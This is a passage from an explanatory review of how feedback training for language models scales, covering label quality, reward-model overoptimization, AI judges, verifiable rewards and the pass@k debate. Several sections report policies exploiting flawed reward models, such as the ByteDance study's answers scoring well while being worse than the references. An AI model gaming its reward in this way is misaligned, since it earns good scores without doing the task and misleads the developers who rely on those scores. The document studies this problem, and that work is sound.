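Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to an early version of the training set produced no gain over the starting model. After eight rounds of collection, a reward model trained on the unchecked pairs averaged 72.2. Removing pairs that failed the checks raised the average to 79.0, and reversing their labels instead of removing them raised it to 83.0. Filtering without human-checked examples gave an average of only 74.2. Even within one collection, the number of labels can therefore be a poor guide to how much a model can learn from them.

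Better labels also made up for a smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The two models differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how much model size better labels can replace. The choice of base model also affected the final models' scores. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8, and one of the same size built on Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 79.3. That difference is larger than the gain from enlarging the Qwen3 model from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters.

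Liu and colleagues also improved results on a kind of test where forum votes had shown no trend. Their Llama model predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors 77.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the best of the 39 public datasets. The flat results in the last row of the table may therefore be due more to the use of forum votes than to human preferences in general.

### A unit for one recipe

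To use a quality-adjusted unit, a developer would give each kind of label a weight q, add up q·H over all sources, and put the total into the scaling formula. No single set of weights fits these results. The weight of a SafeRLHF label relative to an HH-RLHF label would have to differ between safety and reasoning, and the harmlessness comparisons would need a negative weight for predicting visitors' choices. The weights would also depend on the model. When Shen and colleagues selected pairs whose two answers differed most, this often helped their 350-million-parameter reward model but made little difference to the larger ones.

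Money is the obvious alternative, since it puts careful and careless labels on one scale. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost of a dataset as

B ≈ c₁·(human labels) + c₂·(AI labels guided by human examples) + c₃·(pairs sorted automatically)

and illustrate it with prices of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01. A budget is useful for planning, but it measures what the developer spends rather than what the model learns. Any law fitted to it would change with wages and with the price of running the AI models.

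Researchers can fit a scaling law for one recipe at a time. They would fix the source of the prompts, the raters' instructions and tools, and the form of the judgement, then vary only the number of labels and fit the results of each kind of test separately. The values of F and c would apply only to that recipe, much as the constants in a pretraining law apply to one mixture of text.

The need for on-policy labels makes even this harder than it is for text. If raters must judge each model's own outputs, an experiment with five model sizes needs five sets of labels, plus new labels as each policy changes. Reusing one set is cheaper, but it favours whichever model wrote the answers, and the fitted exchange rate would include that advantage.

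## Whether assistants keep improving as feedback training grows

OpenAI's summarisation study showed that too much training against a reward model can make a policy's answers worse. Measuring how this over-optimisation depends on the number of labels is expensive because it requires human ratings at many points in many training runs, and neighbouring points differ only slightly.

### A gain that peaks and then reverses

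Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by replacing the people with a model. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the true measure of quality. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved. The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations.

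The researchers optimised in two ways: reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one, leaving the policy unchanged. To compare the two methods, they measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the starting policy's usual ones, using d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

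Two formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. α sets how much true quality the policy gains per unit of distance before errors build up. β sets how fast that gain shrinks as the answers become less like those the reward model learned from. (It is unrelated to the penalty strength β in InstructGPT's training.) The reduction grows in proportion to d under best-of-n sampling, but only with the logarithm of d under reinforcement learning. The second formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep gain, but the alternatives the researchers tried worked less well.

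Gao and colleagues relate the two terms to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the reward model's score is true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve, then picking high-scoring answers selects partly for noise. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise lowers α but cannot make quality fall, because true quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the answers move away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The researchers attribute most of β to errors of this kind.

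They plotted α and β without printing the values, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Take reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The curve is flat, and the gain largest, at

d = e^(α/β − 1) = e² ≈ 7.4

which is a KL divergence of about 55. The gain there is β·d, or about 1.5 standard deviations. At twice that distance it has dropped to 0.9, and at d ≈ 20 it is zero, so the extra training has undone all the improvement. Now lower β by a quarter, to 0.15. The peak moves out to d ≈ 20, exactly where the first policy had lost everything, and its height doubles to 3.0. Under reinforcement learning, a modest improvement in the reward model's robustness can therefore be worth a great deal. Best-of-n sampling is less sensitive. Its peak lies at d = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, so the same cut in β raises it by only a third.

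The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Few formulas in this literature have been tested on results beyond those used to choose them, though this test involved harder optimisation, not more labels.

The paper illustrates over-optimisation with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge". Given 30, it picked a remark about stirring liquid, and given 100, a description of a tornado. Its own score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from the gold model, a stand-in for human judgement, fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Given 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The experiment can't detect over-optimisation that arises because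 labels fail to capture what people want.

### What moves the peak

With the policy and the 90,000 training labels unchanged, larger reward models gave higher peaks. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients, α and β, changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore lets the policy train for longer and reach a higher peak.

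More labels also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation in experiments with a 12-million-parameter reward model. But α and β did not follow a clean trend as the number of labels grew, so Gao and colleagues could not write a formula for labels as they had for parameters. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that threshold, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

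One check helps show whether labels are an input separate from compute. A reward model that guesses has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 labels reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same labels reduced it to 0.684. A single pass through 8,000 labels, which takes the same amount of training as those four passes, reduced it to 0.655. At this scale, adding compute without adding labels barely improved the reward model.

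Under Anthropic's formula, doubling the labels raises a reward model's accuracy slightly more than quadrupling its parameters, but the two changes may not make the model equally hard to exploit. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out labels would be equally robust, however the developer had reached that loss, and their results at 1,000 answers per prompt gave weak support for this. If they are right, Anthropic's trade-off between labels and parameters would also apply to the assistant, at least roughly. This inference is uncertain, though, because Anthropic's formula predicts accuracy on real conversations, while Gao and colleagues measured loss on synthetic labels. Gao and colleagues tested every combination of reward-model size and label count with best-of-n sampling, but did not fit a formula that covers both.

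Aouad and colleagues do give a joint formula, for labels and distance instead of labels and parameters. Their square-root-of-log curve is one half of it. In full, the gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They derive it from a simple model in which every possible answer has a true quality drawn from the same bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels reveal nothing about any other answer. The policy can then do no better than pick the best answer it has information about, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the draws multiply. Even if every judged answer suited every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the upper limit on the gain only from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. Separately, a policy that must stay within a divergence of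 K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. Whichever limit is lower applies.

Labels and optimisation are therefore complements in this model. More labels help only if the policy is allowed to move away from its starting point, and further optimisation without more labels eventually stops helping or does harm. Multiplying the number of labels by 500 justifies about 6 more units of divergence.

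The derivation assumes that judging one answer gives no information about the quality of another, but reward models are useful because they generalise. The curve still fitted well when the researchers tested real reward models on new prompts. It also held, though slightly less closely, when they randomly flipped a third of the labels and when they replaced best-of-n sampling with a mathematical idealisation of reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest trying policy training and human labels next.

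### Larger assistants and their reward models

Hou and colleagues trained real policies at much larger sizes, using reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. The table gives their results for a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO. MATH contains competition math problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks. During training, the policy generated either 4 or 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored all of them.

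| Training | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 9B reward model, 4 answers | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 9B reward model, 16 answers | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 32B reward model, 4 answers | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 32B reward model, 16 answers | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

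A reward model more than three times as large raised the average score by 1.2 points with 4 answers per prompt, but by only 0.6 with 16. Quadrupling the number of answers added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and almost nothing with the larger one. MMLU scores, which depend mostly on knowledge from pretraining, fell slightly in every row.

The paper's best-known result is that larger policies gained less from RLHF. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling and conclude that current RLHF does not scale as pretraining does.

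The gains shrank as policies grew, whether the researchers used the 32-billion-parameter reward model or the 200-billion-parameter one. The smaller reward model may miss the mistakes of a policy six times its size, but that can't be the whole explanation.

A better objection is that larger models had less room to improve. The 9-billion-parameter policy started with an average of about 32 on the three tests, so its 4.4-point gain closed 6.5% of the gap between its score and 100. A model that started at 71 would close the same share of its gap by gaining 1.9 points. The paper reports the larger policies' gains but not their starting scores, so this could explain all of the decline or only a little of it.

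The shrinking gain is compatible with a constant exchange rate between feedback and parameters. If feedback multiplies a model's effective size, it should help large models less, because their parameter penalty is already smaller. With the exponent from the refitted pretraining law, the gain at 200 billion parameters should be about 34% of the gain at 9 billion, and the observed figure is 43%. The match may be a coincidence, since there is no strong reason for benchmark scores to follow an exponent for next-token loss.

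The labels are also a problem, because only about 40% of the training data came from general conversation. The rest was split evenly between mathematics and code, where the reward model learned from labels marking answers right or wrong. All three tests behind the falling gain have correct answers. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness, the smaller reward model produced the better assistant, and writing 16 answers per prompt lowered the score markedly. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference labels. The AlignBench result is less encouraging than the widely quoted falling gain and more relevant to the effect of human preferences.

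Other studies of policy size don't agree. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started higher and gained less, but both had almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, and they peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. Anthropic's assistants gained about as much reward at every size, but only the larger ones kept or improved their benchmark scores. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and reward models that write out their verdicts. Larger policies reached higher quality when the reward model gave only a verdict. When it reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter policy still reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about 320 steps and the two smallest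 near the end of the run. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy took more steps to cover the same distance, so it should have peaked later. Like Gao and colleagues, the 2026 paper measured quality with a learned model instead of people.

In all these studies the policy grew while the reward model stayed the same. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) enlarged both together. They trained small models at Autodesk to lay out the floors of apartment buildings. One version of each model learned only from automatic checks, such as whether rooms overlap or fall outside the building. The other also learned from a reward model of its own size, trained on practising architects' rankings. Adding the architects' preferences made the layouts worse at about 410 million parameters. The benefit then grew with model size and was greatest at 1.7 billion parameters, the largest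 size they tried.

That is the opposite of what Hou and colleagues found. The simplest explanation is that a larger policy benefits when its reward model improves too. The evidence is thin because it covers a fourfold range of sizes in one specialised task. The judge was Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which agreed with the architects on 77.5% of pairs.

*FLOORA* also reports a result similar to InstructGPT's. Ten human evaluators chose the 0.6-billion-parameter FLOORA model's layout as the best in 89.3% of evaluations, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. But the researchers had pretrained the model on 17.6 billion tokens of synthetic floor plans in a compact notation of their own, so the comparison gives little evidence of how much the feedback helped.

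### More prompts and more labels

When Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts, scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench levelled off early while the reward kept rising. The reward model was fixed, so these results show how far a policy can get on a given set of labels but not what effect more labels would have.

The same limit applies to *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which ByteDance researchers expanded the prompts on a much larger scale, adding 5 million to an original 1 million. They trained a policy of about 25 billion parameters. Performance did not improve with the added prompts, and it peaked after about 3,500 steps before declining.

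To find out why, the researchers looked at the reward model's scores. The model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. On about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's answers scored above 0.5. The researchers read the answers and found that many were worse than the references and had scored well by exploiting the reward model. The higher the score, the more common and severe the problem was.

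They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, reasoning that these were harder both to learn from and to exploit. With a policy of about 150 billion parameters, this raised the overall score on their harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Performance fell when they kept the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% instead. This does not show that quantity itself does harm, because each expansion also added easier prompts on which the reward model was less reliable. Adding prompts of the same difficulty might not have lowered performance.

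Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues varied the amount of human feedback. For each building outline, their model drew four layouts. An architect rated and ranked them, then corrected the best one. Over several rounds, this produced about 10,000 corrected layouts for supervised fine-tuning and 90,000 preference pairs. The researchers then retrained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on the feedback available at successive stages of collection. Performance kept improving, but later batches of feedback added less and less.

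The researchers updated the model between rounds, so the later labels were for better layouts, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of label quantity. In Anthropic's controlled test, labels on better assistants were more useful than the same number of early ones. If that held here, returns would have diminished even sooner with only the early kind of label. The numbers of corrections and rankings also grew together, so either could explain the shape of the curve. The researchers say their work "is not a scaling study", but few other experiments have trained an assistant on several amounts of real human feedback.

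Supervised fine-tuning seems to scale more regularly. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (Szep, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which performance on tasks such as translation and summarisation followed a power law in the number of examples. When developers updated only a small share of the parameters, returns diminished after 10,000 to 40,000 examples, and enlarging the model helped more than adding examples. These tasks have reference answers, so the finding applies more to demonstrations than to preferences.

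The curves for preference labels most closely match the one-time shift. A policy trained against a fixed set of labels reaches a maximum, though that maximum rises with more labels. Neither of the synthetic studies found a point where it stops rising, but on Aouad and colleagues' curve the rise is slow enough to be mistaken for a limit. No study of trained assistants has shown the power-law decline in error for human preferences that the separate-term formula predicts. The exchange-rate reading fits reward models better than policies. For policies, enlarging the model has lowered the gain from feedback, left it unchanged or raised it, depending on the experiment.

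### Whether the labels, the reward model or the training method sets the limit

Disagreement between raters can't be the only cause of the ceiling. Gao and colleagues' labels contained no errors by the gold model's standard, and their policies over-optimised anyway. The smaller reward models also hadn't learned everything they could from the labels, because larger ones reached higher peaks with the same 90,000 labels. Reward models that are too small or trained on too few labels are poor at judging answers unlike those in the training set.

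The ByteDance results also suggest that the reward signal limits improvement. Scores improved throughout training on tasks where a program could check the answer. They improved until about step 2,800 with a reward model that compared answers with known correct ones, but peaked at about step 2,100 and then fell with a reward model that had no correct answer to refer to. The tasks also differed, since programs checked code while the reward model with known answers judged mathematics, but the order is what one would expect if flaws in the reward limited improvement.

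Changing the training algorithm has made less difference. Hou and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, and found almost identical results. Gao and colleagues tried the penalty that InstructGPT used to keep the policy near its starting point, and found that it acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting point, the policy was no better with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

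Some developers train the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too. The formula d(α − β·log d) described how their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, changed with distance d, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Win rates therefore still peak without a reward model. The policy has to generalise from the same limited labels as a reward model would, and it can make the same mistakes.

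Training captures only part of the gain available from a reward model. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, picking the best of several answers improved results much more than training against the same reward model, and *WebGPT* reported a similar result. The ByteDance researchers found that a fully trained policy did only about as well as the SFT model did when the reward model chose one of its five answers. A better algorithm might capture more of that gain, but the result would still depend on the reward model's accuracy.

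Most of the evidence therefore points to the reward signal, and in particular to labels that no longer describe the answers the policy gives. If so, a developer should be able to raise the ceiling by collecting new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh labels at each step, the gain becomes

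R = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

In the earlier example, covering the distance of 7.4 in four steps would raise the gain from about 1.5 standard deviations to 3.5. If each round could reach its own peak, the total gain would grow without limit, in proportion to the number of rounds.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from one round to the next. Gao and colleagues did not test this assumption, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Anthropic's reward model was less accurate on comparisons between the company's later assistants, so α would probably shrink as the answers improved. The ByteDance researchers also see repeated rounds of feedback as a remedy for exploitation of the reward model, but not for the falling diversity of a policy's answers.

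## Replacing human labels with AI judges and checkable answers

Developers who need new human labels every time the policy changes have good reason to look for a cheaper source of feedback. Another language model can compare the policy's answers, or a program can check them when the task has a known solution. If these signals train the policy as well as human labels do, human labels are only one source of a more general input, the reward signal, and developers can get more of it by using more compute.

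### AI judges

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels about harm. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model used it to choose the better of two answers. Those choices trained the reward model in place of crowdworkers' choices. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and the researchers described the method as a partial replacement for RLHF. One of their motives was speed, since a team that changes its objective can edit the principles instead of collecting labels again.

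*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared training on human labels with training on AI labels, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A policy trained on AI labels beat the SFT model in 71% of comparisons on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, while a policy trained on human labels beat it in 73% and 64%. When human evaluators compared the two policies with each other, they chose the AI-labelled one 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, which is no clear difference. The AI-labelled policy did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its replies rated harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled policy and 64% for the SFT model.

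AI labels produced a 68% win rate over the SFT model on summaries even when the judge was no larger than the policy, so the policy can improve without absorbing the knowledge of a larger judge. When the judge scored answers directly during training, with no separate reward model, the win rate was 74%. Direct scoring also avoids stale labels, because the judge always scores the policy's current answers. These are old results on fairly easy tasks, and both human and AI feedback made answers longer, which may have inflated the win rates over the SFT model.

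A reward model trained on AI labels learns the probability that the judge prefers an answer, rather than the probability that a person does. More labels bring the model closer to the judge's preferences, but any systematic difference between the judge and people remains. In the separate-term formula, cheap AI labels could let a developer make H large enough to bring F/H^c close to zero, but the judge's bias would be added to the irreducible error E.

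People can correct some of that bias with far fewer labels than they would need to do all the judging themselves. A 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describes work on combining abundant but biased AI labels with a small amount of high-quality human data. Liu and colleagues did this on a large scale, using a small set of human-checked examples to improve their filtering of 40 million preference pairs. But combining the two does not always help. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, adding AI labels to human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone.

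One argument for giving H its own symbol was that a label requires a person's time, while a pretraining token requires compute. AI labels weaken this argument because they require compute too.

### Checkable answers

Mathematics and programming allow a simpler method because a program can check the answers. The policy attempts a problem, and the program compares its final answer with the known solution or runs its code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise, and training raises the average reward across all problems. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs no preference labels because nobody has to decide which of two answers is better.

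GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, turns these passes and failures into corrections by comparing answers to the same problem. Each answer gets the score

(r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

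An answer key has a large advantage over a preference label because, once written, it can be used to grade any number of answers from any policy, including policies that don't exist yet. But problems provide no training signal once a model always solves them, so a set that was hard enough for last year's model may be too easy for this year's.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known example. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used in pretraining. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

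### The curve for training compute

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others, with 16 attempts at each. The share of attempts that passed followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

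C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B were 1, a run using ten times C_mid would achieve 91% of the possible gain, and one using a hundred times C_mid would achieve 99%.

The researchers combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL, whose fitted ceiling was 0.61. They then fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and forecast the next 50,000, and the results closely followed the forecast. Almost nobody has done this for human feedback. Judging by predictability, the case for treating reinforcement-learning compute as a scaling dimension is much stronger than the case for preference labels.

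The ceiling depends on the training setup as well as the model. Calculating the last layer's outputs at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, so rounding errors had caused part of the earlier limit. The loss function also changed the ceiling, while the order of the problems mostly changed how fast the model approached it. A larger model had a higher ceiling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

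Khatri and colleagues state that their formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. In their setup, more compute meant more passes over the same problems, so the ceiling of 0.61 can't be used to predict the effect of training on ten times as many problems. Human-feedback experiments that trained a policy for longer against an unchanged reward model, such as the one in which Hou and colleagues found a plateau, also didn't test the effect of more data.

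It is also hard to estimate a performance ceiling before training reaches it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both fits explained more than 99% of the variation on average. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and worse for coding and planning.

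Reinforcement-learning compute also does not replace pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, small enough for the researchers to vary both stages. Models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

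### Training longer or thinking longer

A reasoning model can also use more inference compute, the compute spent on each answer, by writing a longer chain of thought before answering. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, one against training compute and the other against inference compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the slopes in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025).

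A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the slope. Because the scale is logarithmic, half the slope means that the same gain requires the square of the multiplier, so matching 100 times the inference compute takes 100², or 10,000, times the training compute. This estimate is sensitive to small differences in reading the chart. Using the four percentages directly, without rounding the slope ratio to half, gives a little over 4,000.

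Ord concluded that developers could afford such increases only because they had started from a very low base. Most future gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which, unlike training, a company pays for every time someone uses the model.

The research organisation Epoch AI gave the main reply in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs well, but calls the evidence on slopes thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and plotted only a few points. Better algorithms can also steepen the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as an older recipe, though the comparison used much less compute than OpenAI did.

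Epoch AI also disputes that the cost of inference is a lasting burden. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, another OpenAI model reached about the same score with 5 million. The later model's price per token was higher, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, although benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models behind some of that fall.

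One explanation for the shallow slope is that reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each unit of compute, since a model may write thousands of tokens to earn a single pass or fail. But a commenter in *How well does RL scale*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, pointed out that a constant inefficiency only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic scale. The curve flattens only if training becomes less efficient as it goes on.

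Ord replied that it probably does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the compute needed for a training step rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. This effect alone would halve the slope. The commenter agreed with the calculation and suggested controlling answer length as a remedy.

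The replies weaken the figure of 10,000 more than the general point. Whichever slope is right, the dispute is about two ways of using compute, neither of which involves preference labels. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) likewise lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning as the three scaling axes for the company's new model.

### Elicitation or new ability

OpenAI described InstructGPT's training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They can test this on a large scale because a program can grade thousands of attempts.

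The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from about 10% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model scores 96% and the trained model 50%.

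Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base and trained versions of models from several families on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

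Lucky guesses do not seem to explain it. The researchers read the correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models could solve, and found that the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 it solved. They concluded that the training made good answers more frequent without adding new ones, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did extend what the model could solve.

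In several later papers, researchers accept the measurements but not the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others that had been solvable no longer were, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Chance could account for part of these changes. A problem that a model solves on average once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of looking unsolvable in 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of being solved in the next 256. A separate experiment is more convincing because when the researchers trained only on the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

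*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training samples 16 answers, there is an 85% chance that all of them are wrong. The model may therefore settle on a wrong approach before training rewards the right one. On this account, the losses are a flaw in current methods that better ones could fix.

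Cheng and colleagues found that the result depends on the model, the training data and the test. One-attempt scores (pass@1) mostly rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics raised both scores on BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, with pass@1 going from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a coding test.

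They also compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers is a small sample, so the base model may already have had many of those strategies but used them rarely. The researchers prove that changing only how often a model uses its existing strategies can either raise or lower pass@k, so a change in pass@k doesn't establish whether training added new abilities.

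The distinction may be less sharp than the dispute suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) starts from the fact that a long solution fails if any step fails. With 50 steps and an 80% chance of getting each one right, a model succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. Whether to call this elicitation is largely a matter of definition.

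Some starting ability seems to be necessary. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), 3-billion-parameter models failed to reason about cause and effect both before and after training, while models of 7 billion parameters and above generally benefited. Outside help can supply the ability a model lacks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond their limit before applying reinforcement learning, and both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above the base model's. This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, because the teacher supplied something the base model did not have.

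A high pass@k helps only someone who can recognise the right answer. A developer with a test suite can draw 1,000 programs and keep the one that passes. A person who asks for advice about a contract gets one answer and may be unable to check it, so a model that is right more often on the first attempt is better for that person, even if it no longer finds some rare solutions.

### Where people are still needed

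Checkable rewards move human work from judging answers to creating tasks. People have to write the problems, establish the correct solutions and build the tests, and they have to make the tasks harder as models improve. The LessWrong commenter expects spending on this work to grow. Adding compute was cheaper than improving data while reinforcement learning was small, but as training runs become expensive, better and more varied data becomes a better value.

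Developers' announcements are consistent with that, though they give few figures. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026, it said it had increased training compute on coding tasks and widened the range of training environments (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). An environment is a task together with the tools for attempting it and a way of scoring the result. Epoch AI thinks that better and more diverse environments account for much of the recent progress in reinforcement learning.

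Expertise is harder to automate. Meta lists no human input among its scaling axes for Muse Spark, but more than 1,000 physicians helped it curate training data to improve the model's answers about health. Meta did not publish how many hours they worked or whether they wrote answers, compared them or set criteria for judging them.

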